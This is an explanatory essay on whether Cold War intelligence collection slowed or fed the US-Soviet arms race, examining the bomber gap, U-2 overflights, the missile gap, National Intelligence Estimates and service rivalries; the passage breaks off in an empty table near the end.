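# Cold War evidence on whether intelligence collection dampened or fed arms races

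## How can spying on a rival slow or speed an arms race?

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly ever fought each other directly during the Cold War, but each built weapons partly in response to what the other had or might soon have, which is what historians mean by an arms race. They also spied on each other with aircraft, satellites, radio receivers and human agents, more heavily than any states had done before in peacetime. In *Did intelligence matter in the Cold War?*, Herman, McDonald and Mastny (2006) asked what difference this spying made, and their answers do not quite agree. Herman, who spent a career in British intelligence, estimated that the American effort involved some 200,000 people at its height, and the Soviet effort even more.

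The United States alone had the atomic bomb until 1949, when Soviet scientists tested one years before American intelligence expected it. In 1953, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had 120 nuclear weapons and the United States had more than 1,100. The Soviet Union also had trouble delivering its weapons. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period, points out that Soviet medium bombers could barely reach North America, even on a one-way flight. The race therefore centered on delivery systems, which were first intercontinental bombers, then intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could fly from one country to the other, and missiles fired from submarines. Planners on both sides feared a first strike, a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy the victim's ability to hit back.

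### Who could see what

Outsiders could see almost nothing of Soviet bases, deployed weapons and arms factories, except on occasions the authorities staged, such as the May Day parade in Moscow. Before the satellite era, American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough, including the first ICBM tests, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) from the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents.

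Moscow, by contrast, could learn a lot about its rival from published sources. In the London Review of Books' piece on *Sword and Shield*, a book about Soviet intelligence, the historian Christopher Andrew describes an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, starting the day in Washington with the newspapers and moving on to *Aviation Week*. By lunchtime the officer would have gathered enough to be tried for espionage in the Soviet Union, where even telephone directories were secret. But in Herman's view, the Soviet regime could not believe anything it had not learned by espionage, and often discounted even its stolen secrets for fear that the West had planted them.

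To reduce the secrecy, President Eisenhower proposed at a Geneva summit in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of all their military installations and let each other's aircraft inspect them from the air, as *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan* recounts. Soviet leaders refused, saying the flights would simply legalise espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Open Skies Treaty*. Mastny, a historian of the Soviet bloc, doubts that a wish to cheat was the main reason. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried more about how such openness would affect closed communist societies. A year after the summit, American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

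### How Washington decided what it believed

The American government recorded its view of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgements of its intelligence agencies. General Walter Bedell Smith made NIEs a regular product after he took over the CIA in October 1950. The Korean War was then more than three months old, and he found that the agency had not yet written an estimate on Korea.

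In rough outline, a customer, often the National Security Council, asked a question. A committee of the agencies' intelligence chiefs put it on the programme, and a CIA office wrote a short paper specifying what the estimate had to answer. The agencies sent in what they knew, and the CIA office wrote a draft. A board of senior scholars and officers criticised the draft sharply, and representatives of every agency then argued over it paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the chiefs met to approve the text. The estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, the head of the CIA, whom a majority of chiefs could not outvote. A chief who disagreed could put a dissent in a footnote.

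An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks. The big annual papers on Soviet forces could take six to eight months, and the staff timed them for November or December to fit the budget cycle.

The Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence branches all took part in the meetings that produced the estimates, and each service wanted money for weapons that made sense only against a particular kind of Soviet threat. Because the estimates affected budgets, as McDonald, a former chief historian of the CIA, observes, the meetings were contentious and dissenting footnotes multiplied. In the early 1960s, for example, Army Intelligence dissented from a draft that held that the Soviets would probably not fight an indecisive conventional war without turning to nuclear weapons. If every European war went nuclear at once, the United States would have little need of a large army. The officers who wrote such footnotes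 may have been sincere, since they had spent their careers equating the strength of their service with the safety of the country, but the effect on the estimate was much the same as if they had been cynical.

Whoever wrote the forecasts, analysts had so little evidence that they tended to work out what Soviet industry could produce if the leadership gave it priority. A March 1956 NIE on Soviet forces for attacking the United States described forces "which the USSR could acquire" by 1959 and was likely to acquire, but added that this could not be predicted with confidence. Such caveats tend to get lost as an estimate is passed on, and readers who then treat what a rival could build as what it will build are working from a worst-case estimate.

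### Activities, knowledge and capability

People who argue about whether spying slowed or sped up the arms race are often talking about different things. Herman distinguishes between intelligence activities, the knowledge they produce, and the ability to keep obtaining it.

Intelligence activities include flights, listening stations, ships off the coast and agents. The rival notices many of them and reacts whether or not the spy learns anything. The knowledge these activities produce ranges from a count of bombers to a judgement about what the rival's leadership wants.

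Capability, a government's confidence that it could find out if something changed, is harder to see. Herman's main example is the Western warning system, in which staff watched Soviet forces around the clock for departures from routine. Hardly any of their reports required action, because the attack never came. But in Herman's account, American presidents never believed that another Pearl Harbor was imminent. They may have trusted the system more than it deserved, since it gave no warning of the Soviet military moves against Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968. It was never tested against an attack on the West, so the reassurance came from the belief that it would work.

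Military theorists have long described a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind. In a 2011 essay that Schaefer (2024) republished as *Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance*, Herman argues that intelligence has its own version, because governments gained confidence from collection that alarmed its targets. Secrecy made this worse, because the analysts who wrote Western assessments of Soviet behaviour rarely knew the extent of their own side's provocative collection and covert action. They could easily have read a Soviet reaction as unprompted hostility.

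### Six routes from spying to weapons

Six routes follow from Herman's scheme. Four of them run through knowledge.

Spying can slow an arms race by correcting an exaggerated estimate of a rival's forces. If a government believes that its rival has 500 missiles and photographs show ten, it has less reason to build 500 of its own, provided that its leaders trust the photographs and were building because they feared the 500. The obvious test cases are the bomber gap and the missile gap, two Soviet leads that Americans wrongly feared in the 1950s.

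Intelligence can also confirm a real threat. Britain strengthened its air defences after intelligence on new Soviet aircraft reinforced its earlier assessments. Whether accurate intelligence slows an arms race depends on whether people had previously imagined a greater threat.

Spying can also expose a weakness, either in a state's own weapons or in its rival's. Britain cancelled a battle tank programme after intelligence suggested that the tank would do badly against its likely Soviet opponent. A state that discovers its rival is weak may relax or may press its advantage. If the rival was bluffing and learns that the bluff has failed, it has a new reason to build in earnest.

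Spying can also speed an arms race through theft, because a stolen design saves engineers years of work. According to Mastny, Western nuclear secrets let the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. The Soviet Union kept collecting Western technology, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* counted over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s that benefited from Western documents and hardware, although "benefited" could cover anything from a whole guidance system to a useful manual. Mostly the Soviet side gained this way, since Western services did not have the job of acquiring Soviet designs to copy.

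The remaining two routes do not depend on any particular secret. First, collection can provoke a rival. An aircraft deep inside a country's airspace looks to air defence crews like a possible attack, and gives their commanders an argument for more radars, interceptors and missiles. Second, a lasting ability to observe a rival can make arms limits verifiable. Neither superpower would accept a ceiling on its missiles unless it had some way to check that the other was complying. The negotiators of the first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could see them.

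### Two kinds of stability

An arms race can be dangerous in two ways, and spying may reduce one danger while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons, while crisis stability means that neither has a strong reason to strike first in a confrontation.

The warning system bears mainly on crisis stability. It gave presidents a reason to wait, but it did not obviously reduce the number of missiles either side planned to have. Satellite photography of silos can have opposing effects. A reliable count removes one motive for building extra missiles, which helps arms-race stability, but the photographs also show each silo's location, which an attacker needs to plan a first strike. Operation RYAN, the Soviet search in the early 1980s for signs of a coming Western attack, bears almost entirely on crisis stability,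 so evidence that it was dangerous would do little to show whether spying made the superpowers build more weapons.

### What would count as evidence

To judge whether intelligence slowed or sped up an arms race, a historian needs to know what leaders believed about the rival, what was true, what they built, and what they would have built if they had believed something else.

Even establishing what each side believed is harder than it sounds. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When the board responsible asked its members what the phrase meant, one put the odds of attack at 80 in 100, another at 20, and the rest in between. The problem is far worse on the Soviet side, because the archives were still closed to outsiders when Herman and colleagues wrote.

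The evidence can usually establish an intelligence error but not its effect on the arms race, as the count of Soviet army divisions shows. In the early Cold War, Western analysts put the peacetime Soviet army at around 175 divisions and assumed that all of them were active. Around 1960 they realized that about a third were at full strength, a third were at partial strength, and a third were little more than a cadre waiting for recruits. By then, the image of overwhelming Soviet superiority had already taken hold. The record shows what forces the West built in the meantime, but not whether Western governments would have built less with the right figure in 1950.

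In every Cold War case, it is hard to tell what would have been built without the intelligence, because industry, politics, past investment and rivalry among the services also drove weapons programmes. Herman remarks that it took a lot of intelligence to change the course of a Western defence programme. Forecasts make the effect of intelligence even harder to judge, because a worst-case estimate can be self-fulfilling. If one side builds against the forecast and the other responds, the forecast may look accurate a decade later.

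Some analysts doubt that the two sides responded much to each other. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* reviewed American decisions since the late 1960s and concluded that history disproves the idea that American building drives Soviet building and American restraint brings Soviet restraint. The institute has a stake in that conclusion because it is defending current American nuclear modernisation against the same idea, and "disproves" is a strong word for a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the conclusion is even partly right, though, better knowledge of the rival did less to slow or speed the arms race than either admirers or critics of spying suppose.

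McDonald credits satellite intelligence with having "stabilized and eventually ended" the arms race. Herman, looking at much the same history, finds fewer traceable effects on particular decisions than one would expect from the size of the effort. There is no Cold War without satellites to compare against, so the best available test is to see what governments chose to build after their knowledge changed sharply and little else did. Such cases are rare. The best candidate is the arrival of photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, in 1960 and 1961, but a new president took office during that period, which makes the effect of the photographs harder to isolate.

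### A short timeline, 1945 to 1984

- 1945: Igor Gouzenko, who worked at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defects and reveals the extent of Soviet espionage in the West.
- 1947: The National Security Act creates the CIA.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first nuclear device.
- November 1950: The new Board of National Estimates produces its first NIE.
- July 1955: Eisenhower proposes Open Skies at Geneva. Soviet air displays that summer feed American fears of a bomber gap.
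- 4 July 1956: A U-2 flies over the Soviet Union for the first time.
- August to October 1957: The Soviet Union tests an ICBM, then launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Talk of a missile gap follows.
- 1 May 1960: A Soviet missile brings down a U-2, which ends the overflights.
- August 1960: Corona returns its first photographs.
- September 1961: The CIA reports that the Soviet Union is the side behind in ICBMs.
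- 14 October 1962: A U-2 photographs Soviet missile sites in Cuba.
- May 1972: The first strategic arms agreements bar each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites.
- Early 1980s: KGB chief Yuri Andropov orders Operation RYAN.
- November 1983: NATO, the Western alliance, rehearses its nuclear release procedures in the exercise Able Archer, and some Soviet forces go on alert.
- Early 1984: British intelligence, drawing on its agent Oleg Gordievsky, concludes that Soviet fears of an American first strike had been real.

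## What caused the bomber gap, and what did the U-2 change?

The bomber gap was the belief, common in Washington in the mid-1950s, that the Soviet Union was building long-range jet bombers faster than the United States and would soon have more of them. The Soviet Union never came close to overtaking the United States. The scare began when analysts forecast a fleet of hundreds from a few aircraft at air shows. It lasted partly because the best evidence against the forecast was too secret to show most of the people arguing about it.

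### From ten aircraft to eight hundred

In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new jet bomber, which NATO later called the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 programme, it looked to American analysts like the Soviet answer to the B-52, which was only then going into production, and they were surprised that it owed nothing to American or British designs. Photographs from the 1954 May Day air show soon appeared widely in the aviation press. An official estimate that year still projected only about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

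According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten Bison bombers seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations at the Aviation Day display of July 1955, so that they looked like at least 20. Because an air force never has all its aircraft fit to fly at once, analysts allowed for the missing ones and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 40.

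Accounts of the show differ. The same CIA history dates the Bison display to Aviation Day in one passage and to May Day in another. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes ten bombers of two types flying past six times, which observers took for 60 aircraft. In all the accounts, observers counted the same aircraft more than once.

The appearance of so many new bombers so soon suggested a crash programme, and that summer the Soviets also showed three Bears, heavy bombers with turboprop engines. Analysts therefore considered how many heavy bombers Soviet industry could build. In the CIA's special estimate *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957), the agencies forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. They judged that Soviet industry could build this many if Moscow gave heavy bombers a larger share of its aircraft factories.

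In a footnote, Army Intelligence questioned the estimate that the Soviet Union would have 500 Bisons by mid-1960. The Soviet Union had about 40 in October 1956 and was building two or three a month, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. At that rate, it would have about 180 by mid-1960. To reach 500, it would have to build 460 more in 45 months, or more than ten a month. Plants making other aircraft would have to switch to Bisons soon, and every factory would have to run at or near its best rate. The Army wanted the estimate to give a range of 180 to 500, but the other agencies kept the single figure of 500.

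The agencies expected heavy bomber production to quadruple mostly because they thought the Soviet Union needed the bombers. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), in which the agencies checked their own estimates for signs that Moscow had fooled them, states this reasoning most clearly. They argued that the Soviet Union required a powerful force that could strike North America, and that it would build heavy bombers because only manned bombers could provide such a force for some years. They conceded that direct evidence from Soviet sources had little influence on the forecast because there was so little of it.

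The forecast's weak point was its assumption that Soviet leaders would pay for a large bomber force while they waited for missiles. They were apparently never satisfied with the Bison bomber, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) listed a Soviet shift to missiles among the developments that might force a revision. The forecasters also admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us", but they still forecast 700 heavy bombers.

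The trick at the air show explains only the early count of about 40, though popular accounts often blame it for the whole episode. The Soviet Union soon had roughly that many. On 26 April 1956, reliable observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. The increase from 40 to 500 came from the analysts' own assumptions. In their 1957 review, they doubted that Moscow had tricked them into overcounting the existing fleet, since it had passed up easy ways to inflate the count. They were less sure about the forecast and could not rule out "self-deception".

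### Forecasts and aircraft

The table below compares the agencies' figures with what the Soviet Union built. The figures from the last two estimates come from a comparison in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide. They include tankers as well as heavy bombers, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

| Date of estimate | Thought to be in service | Forecast |
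|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | About 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| August 1956 | – | 90 Bisons, 130 Bears by mid-1957 |
| January 1957 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 500 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1960 |
| May 1957 (internal memo) | 35–45 Bisons, 30–40 Bears | No new figure, but doubts about 800 by mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 90–150 of all types | 400–600 of all types by 1960 |
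| December 1958 | 100–125 of all types | 100–200 of all types by 1960 |
| **What the Soviet Union had** | | **Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears kept in service** |

Some counts put Bison production nearer 125, which makes little difference here. The 1954 jet bomber forecast, made before the air show, came closest. Even the Army's dissent of January 1957 was too high, since its lowest figures added up to 420 heavy bombers.

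### What the U-2 photographed

Between 4 and 10 July 1956, U-2s based in West Germany made five flights over the Soviet Union. On 4 July the pilot photographed the Leningrad shipyards and crossed several major airfields, looking for Bisons. The next day's flight went past Moscow and covered the Fili factory, which built the Bison, and the airfield where the Soviets tested it. Three more flights on 9 and 10 July covered Ukraine, Belorussia and Crimea, although a broken shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. Eisenhower stopped the flights after a Soviet protest.

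Photo interpreters worked on the U-2 film until the end of August. They found no Bison bombers at any of the nine long-range bomber bases photographed, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. According to the CIA's U-2 history, the interpreters could now end the controversy.

In another version of the story, the photographs at first made the bomber gap look worse. Martin Knutson, who flew one of the missions on 9 July, recalled seeing about 30 Bisons parked at a single airfield. Analysts supposedly multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases and took the result as proof of a huge fleet, when Knutson had photographed nearly all the Bisons there were. The details are shaky, because Knutson named the base as Engels, which is far south-east of Moscow and does not fit the route. Still, there could have been 30 Bisons at one airfield and none at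 nine others, so the sighting and the CIA's account may both be right.

The estimates do not support either version of what happened next. Analysts' count of Bisons in service stayed at about 40 in the second half of 1956, when it should have risen sharply if they had multiplied 30 Bisons by the number of bases. The 1957 deception review even mentions that the latest evidence, which probably included the U-2 photographs, had led the agencies to reduce their earlier figures. But more than four months after the interpreters finished, the agencies were still predicting 800 heavy bombers, a forecast that should have fallen if the photographs had ended the controversy.

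The photographs helped establish how many Bisons existed. They were strong evidence against the Air Force's figure of almost 100, although the agencies' joint estimate in March had already put the number in service at about 40. Most of the American argument was about how many bombers Soviet planners would order over the next four years, which the photographs could not show.

The forecast lost credibility because the expected bombers did not appear. It implied that the Soviet Union would have close to 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by May 1957. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the Board of National Estimates put the actual numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, and noted that the programme had "again lagged behind our estimates". The board now doubted the forecast of 800 bombers. However, there were inconclusive signs that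 Bison production was increasing, and the board advised waiting for the annual estimate instead of correcting one contentious number separately.

Officials were also still seeking more photographs. The AGGB-Katalog, a German library catalogue, lists a February 1957 memo in favor of treating Soviet heavy bomber factories as highest-priority targets. The memo's existence suggests that the matter had not been settled the previous August.

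In November 1957 the agencies cut their forecast to between 400 and 600, but the services disagreed over the figures. The Air Force claimed that they covered bombers alone, the Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, and the Navy would accept only the lower limit. In the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (1958), the agencies finally concluded that Moscow had probably decided against a rapid build-up with its existing heavy bombers. That estimate was completed in December 1958, nearly two and a half years after the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a briefing to the National Security Council in June 1959, reported a "continued very low level of activity" in heavy bomber production.

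### What the error cost

The political damage came as early as 1956, when Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions and the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on American air power. The Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, told senators that year that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He said the Soviet Union could keep its lead for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting". Twining presented this forecast as a reason for alarm, although the forecast itself was in doubt.

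Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's bombers, testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 and might therefore feel that it should attack. Symington's hearings ended with the conclusion that Moscow would achieve strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money.

The bomber gap scare at most enlarged or sped up an American bomber programme that was going to be very large anyway. The United States eventually built more than 2,000 B-47 medium bombers and almost 750 B-52s. But the B-47 entered service in 1953, the year before the May Day photographs of the Bison caused alarm, and the B-52 was already on its way into production. As early as January 1948, a presidential commission on air policy had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

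The U-2 may have limited the number of bombers added. According to the CIA's U-2 history, its photographs gave the White House the evidence to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, later called the photographs "million-dollar" photography, and the historians thought they were worth more.

This is the best evidence from the episode that spying slowed the arms race, but it comes from the agency that ran the flights. Eisenhower might well have turned the Air Force down without the photographs, because he was trying to hold down budget deficits and already thought people were exaggerating the threat. The photographs let him refuse with less fear of being wrong when his generals were predicting defeat. But they could not settle the argument in Congress, because almost nobody there knew they existed.

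### Evidence the president could not show

Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting how he had obtained them. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and the government publicly claimed that the U-2 studied the weather. When Moscow protested in July 1956, blaming a US Air Force bomber, Washington replied that no American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union. That was literally true, because the CIA ran the flights with an unarmed civilian aircraft.

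Eisenhower also worried about opinion at home. He told Dulles that Soviet protests were one thing, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another". He ordered that nobody mention the project outside the executive branch, or inside it to anyone who did not directly need to know.

Dulles had by then briefed two senior senators, and he later briefed two members of the House. For the next four years, these four were the only members of Congress with official knowledge of the U-2. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without explaining where they came from, and some members of Congress suspected a political motive. They suggested that either someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. The suspicion was reasonable given what they knew, because the administration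 wanted to spend less and they could see no evidence for the lower figures.

Questions about the bomber estimates evidently continued. When officials circulated the CIA's *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957) the following March, they sent a copy to the agency's legislative counsel, who handled its dealings with Congress.

Secrecy also limited the use of U-2 photographs within the CIA. The security office kept them in a locked room, gave clearances only to people in particular posts, and barred U-2 information from CIA publications. Many analysts therefore never saw material that would have helped their estimates. This may partly explain why the forecast of January 1957 was still so high, although Dulles, who issued it, knew about the flights.

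According to Weapons and Warfare, Eisenhower told Congress in January 1961, shortly before leaving office, that the bomber gap "was always a fiction". By then the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 and exposed the programme, and Americans were arguing about missiles instead of bombers.

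## What caused the missile gap, and how did Corona help end it?

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. It took hold late in 1957, as the bomber gap was losing credibility, and lasted until September 1961. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents on the episode, conclude that the United States was in fact ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready to fire by mid-1961, but it had only four launchers.

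### Sputnik, Khrushchev and the Senate

Moscow announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it put Sputnik into orbit. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Some officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, thought the Soviet Union might have 1,000. The United States expected to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

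The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that no solid evidence supported the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs. In his account, analysts had predicted about 500 intercontinental bombers, and when those failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence in effect applied the same number to missiles. This oversimplifies a little, because the agencies had not yet given up their forecast of a large bomber fleet. But Kaplan is probably right about the reasoning. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to destroy America's bombers on the ground, and Sputnik suggested a new way for it to get one.

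The Soviet missile that American analysts called the SS-6 was an excellent space rocket but a clumsy weapon. It weighed about half a million pounds, roughly twice as much as an Atlas, and depended on railways and massive launch facilities. Its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American intelligence did not work this out until 1961.

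On 5 February 1959, during his six-month ultimatum to the West over Germany, Khrushchev boasted that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, according to a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter that appears in the same collection.

By August 1958 American sensors, including a radar in Turkey, had detected only six Soviet ICBM test firings. Senator Symington, who had led the bomber gap hearings, did not believe the count. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile, and told CIA director Allen Dulles that his staff were misleading him about the number of tests. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It guessed that Lanphier's friends in the Air Force had counted firings of shorter-range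 missiles.

Lanphier rightly questioned how six tests could fit a forecast of 100 operational missiles by 1959 or 1960, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the test count was wrong, but over the next several months Dulles and his staff concluded that the error was in the forecast. By August 1959 the total had reached 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel judged that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash programme.

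This change got Dulles into trouble. On 29 January 1960 he testified before two Senate panels chaired by Lyndon Johnson. A year earlier, the Secretary of Defense had said the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The new Secretary said there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Johnson wanted to know why the government had changed the basis for its estimates.

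Dulles replied that the new estimate also rested on better evidence about the Soviet programme. For planning purposes, he said, the Soviet Union had "a few, say ten" ICBMs ready to fire. The senators had reason to be suspicious. Estimating what a rival will build is the right way to correct a worst-case estimate, but it requires evidence about the rival's plans, and the CIA had not yet identified a single launch site outside the test range.

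John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an analyst at the agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalled that newspapers were crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles. The analyst defended Kennedy, who had received official briefings as the Democratic nominee, as merely reflecting the intelligence estimates of the time. That defense is generous, because by the campaign the agencies' estimates differed by a factor of more than three, and according to Kaplan most Senate Democrats had heard only the Air Force's figures.

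### The forecasts and the launchers

The agencies approved NIE 11-8-59 in February 1960. For the first time, they treated missiles on launchers as the main measure of strength, because missiles in storage could not be used in a surprise attack. The low end of their estimate assumed that one factory was making ICBMs, and the high end assumed two. Six months later, in NIE 11-8-60, they could not agree on a range. That estimate charted three possible Soviet programmes and had 36 dissenting footnotes.

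The table compares both forecasts with the true number of launchers, which analysts reconstructed later in the 1960s.

| | NIE 11-8-59, most agencies | NIE 11-8-59, Air Force | NIE 11-8-60, Army and Navy | NIE 11-8-60, CIA | NIE 11-8-60, Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 50 | Between the other two | About 200 | 4 |
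| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | – | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |

In the first estimate, the agencies' figure for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Their figure for mid-1963 was only four or five times too high, because the Soviet Union had begun to build missiles in earnest by then. Even the Army and Navy expected twice as many missiles in 1963 as the Soviet Union actually had.

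The CIA and the Air Force disagreed more about the number of Soviet missiles than about the danger they posed. Those missiles could cripple most of SAC's airbases by mid-1961 under the Air Force's estimate, and by the end of that year under the CIA's. The bombers would stay safe through 1961 only under the Army and Navy's estimate, which left just American cities at risk.

### Why the error lasted

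The agencies had seen very little of the Soviet Union. According to a CIA study from July 1960, reprinted in Ruffner's *Corona* (1995), almost half of Soviet territory was unsuitable for long-range missiles because it was permafrost, mountain, swamp, water or city. Between January 1959 and June 1960, U-2 photographs had covered 13.6% of the rest, and only 3.6% in the eight regions where analysts most expected to find missiles. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months during the controversy, and they ended for good in May 1960.

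Because a missile as big as the SS-6 had to move by rail, the study also examined how much of the railway network had been observed. The U-2 had photographed 11.5% of the route mileage. Western travellers had ridden along about a third of it, but darkness, fog, speed and the police limited what they could see, and the study estimated that they had usefully observed about 7%. According to the study, it was unsurprising that nobody had found a launch site.

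With so little evidence, analysts estimated the number of missiles from what a factory could produce. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies assumed that one large plant, which they had not identified, would need about 18 months to reach a peak of 10 to 15 ICBMs a month. If it ran without serious interruption, it would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Subtracting missiles for tests, space launches and other uses left 125 to 200 for the armed forces.

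The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an interagency estimate from 1960, shows even more clearly how thin the evidence was. An exhaustive search had established neither a production rate nor an operational site. The agencies still believed that series production was under way, because the tests had gone well and their pace had increased since early 1959. They wrote that these facts lent credibility to Khrushchev's claim. But successful tests could only show that the Soviet Union was able to start mass production. To conclude that it had started, the agencies were relying on the word of Khrushchev, who had every reason to exaggerate.

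Analysts also misread the continued testing of the SS-6. It was their strongest evidence, and they reasonably took it to mean that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. Later, many of them thought early signs of preparations for two newer missiles were SS-6 sites.

As in the bomber gap, each service's forecast suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would give the Air Force more targets and a reason to expect heavier losses, and both justified more American bombers and missiles. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at SAC, gave briefings that purported to prove the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy forecast fewer missiles, but their estimates were easy to dismiss because they competed with the Air Force for money. The Navy's intelligence chief had also spent years refusing to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic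 bomb, so his scepticism about missiles did not persuade others.

The Army and Navy were much closer to the truth, and by June 1961 they had a serious argument that launchers for so large a missile would require major construction, which American intelligence should have noticed. The Soviet Union also normally built a trial launch site at its test range before or alongside operational ones, and no such site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960. A president could not have told whom to believe by looking at which service gained from which estimate.

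Secrecy kept the better arguments about Soviet missile numbers from people who might have used them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, was producing influential studies of how a Soviet surprise attack might destroy the Strategic Air Command. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so RAND's analysts saw only the Air Force's figures. To be cautious, they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some agencies were predicting 50.

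Deception mattered more in the missile gap than in the bomber gap, because Khrushchev boasted about mass production, which was what analysts most needed to know about and could not check. It helped him that his claims followed a real ICBM test and satellite launch, and that many Americans had their own reasons to repeat them.

### How do you show that something is not there?

After the Senate hearing, an angry Dulles ordered a new effort on Soviet ICBMs. The interagency missile committee, chaired by Air Force Colonel Earl McFarland, demanded to see the Air Force's long, closely held list of suspected launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It classed none as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and thought the rest doubtful or wrong. A second group then went through the suspected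 sites at about six a day and, according to the NSA analyst, finished just before the election.

This did not settle the matter, because the Air Force could say that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. CIA analysts then asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. An effort that large should have left traces even in a closed country. But as Kaplan notes, it was hard to know how long to wait for something to happen before concluding that it would not.

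A simple calculation helps to show what a search can establish. Suppose that the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes, each with several launchers. Ten is the low end of what the agencies assumed in June 1961. Suppose also that photographs cover half of the likely sites. If the complexes are scattered at random, each has a one-in-two chance of lying in the half that nobody has photographed. The chance that all ten do is

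0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

Finding none would then be very strong evidence that there were not ten complexes. This calculation is an illustration, not the agencies' method. It assumes that each complex's location is independent of the others and of which areas were photographed, and that interpreters recognise every photographed complex. If they recognised only half of the photographed complexes, the chance of finding none would rise to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If Soviet planners had deliberately put every site where photography was poor, the calculation would be worthless.

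The same sum with the real coverage figures gives the following results.

| Share of likely sites photographed | Chance of missing all of ten complexes | Chance of missing both of two |
|---|---|---|
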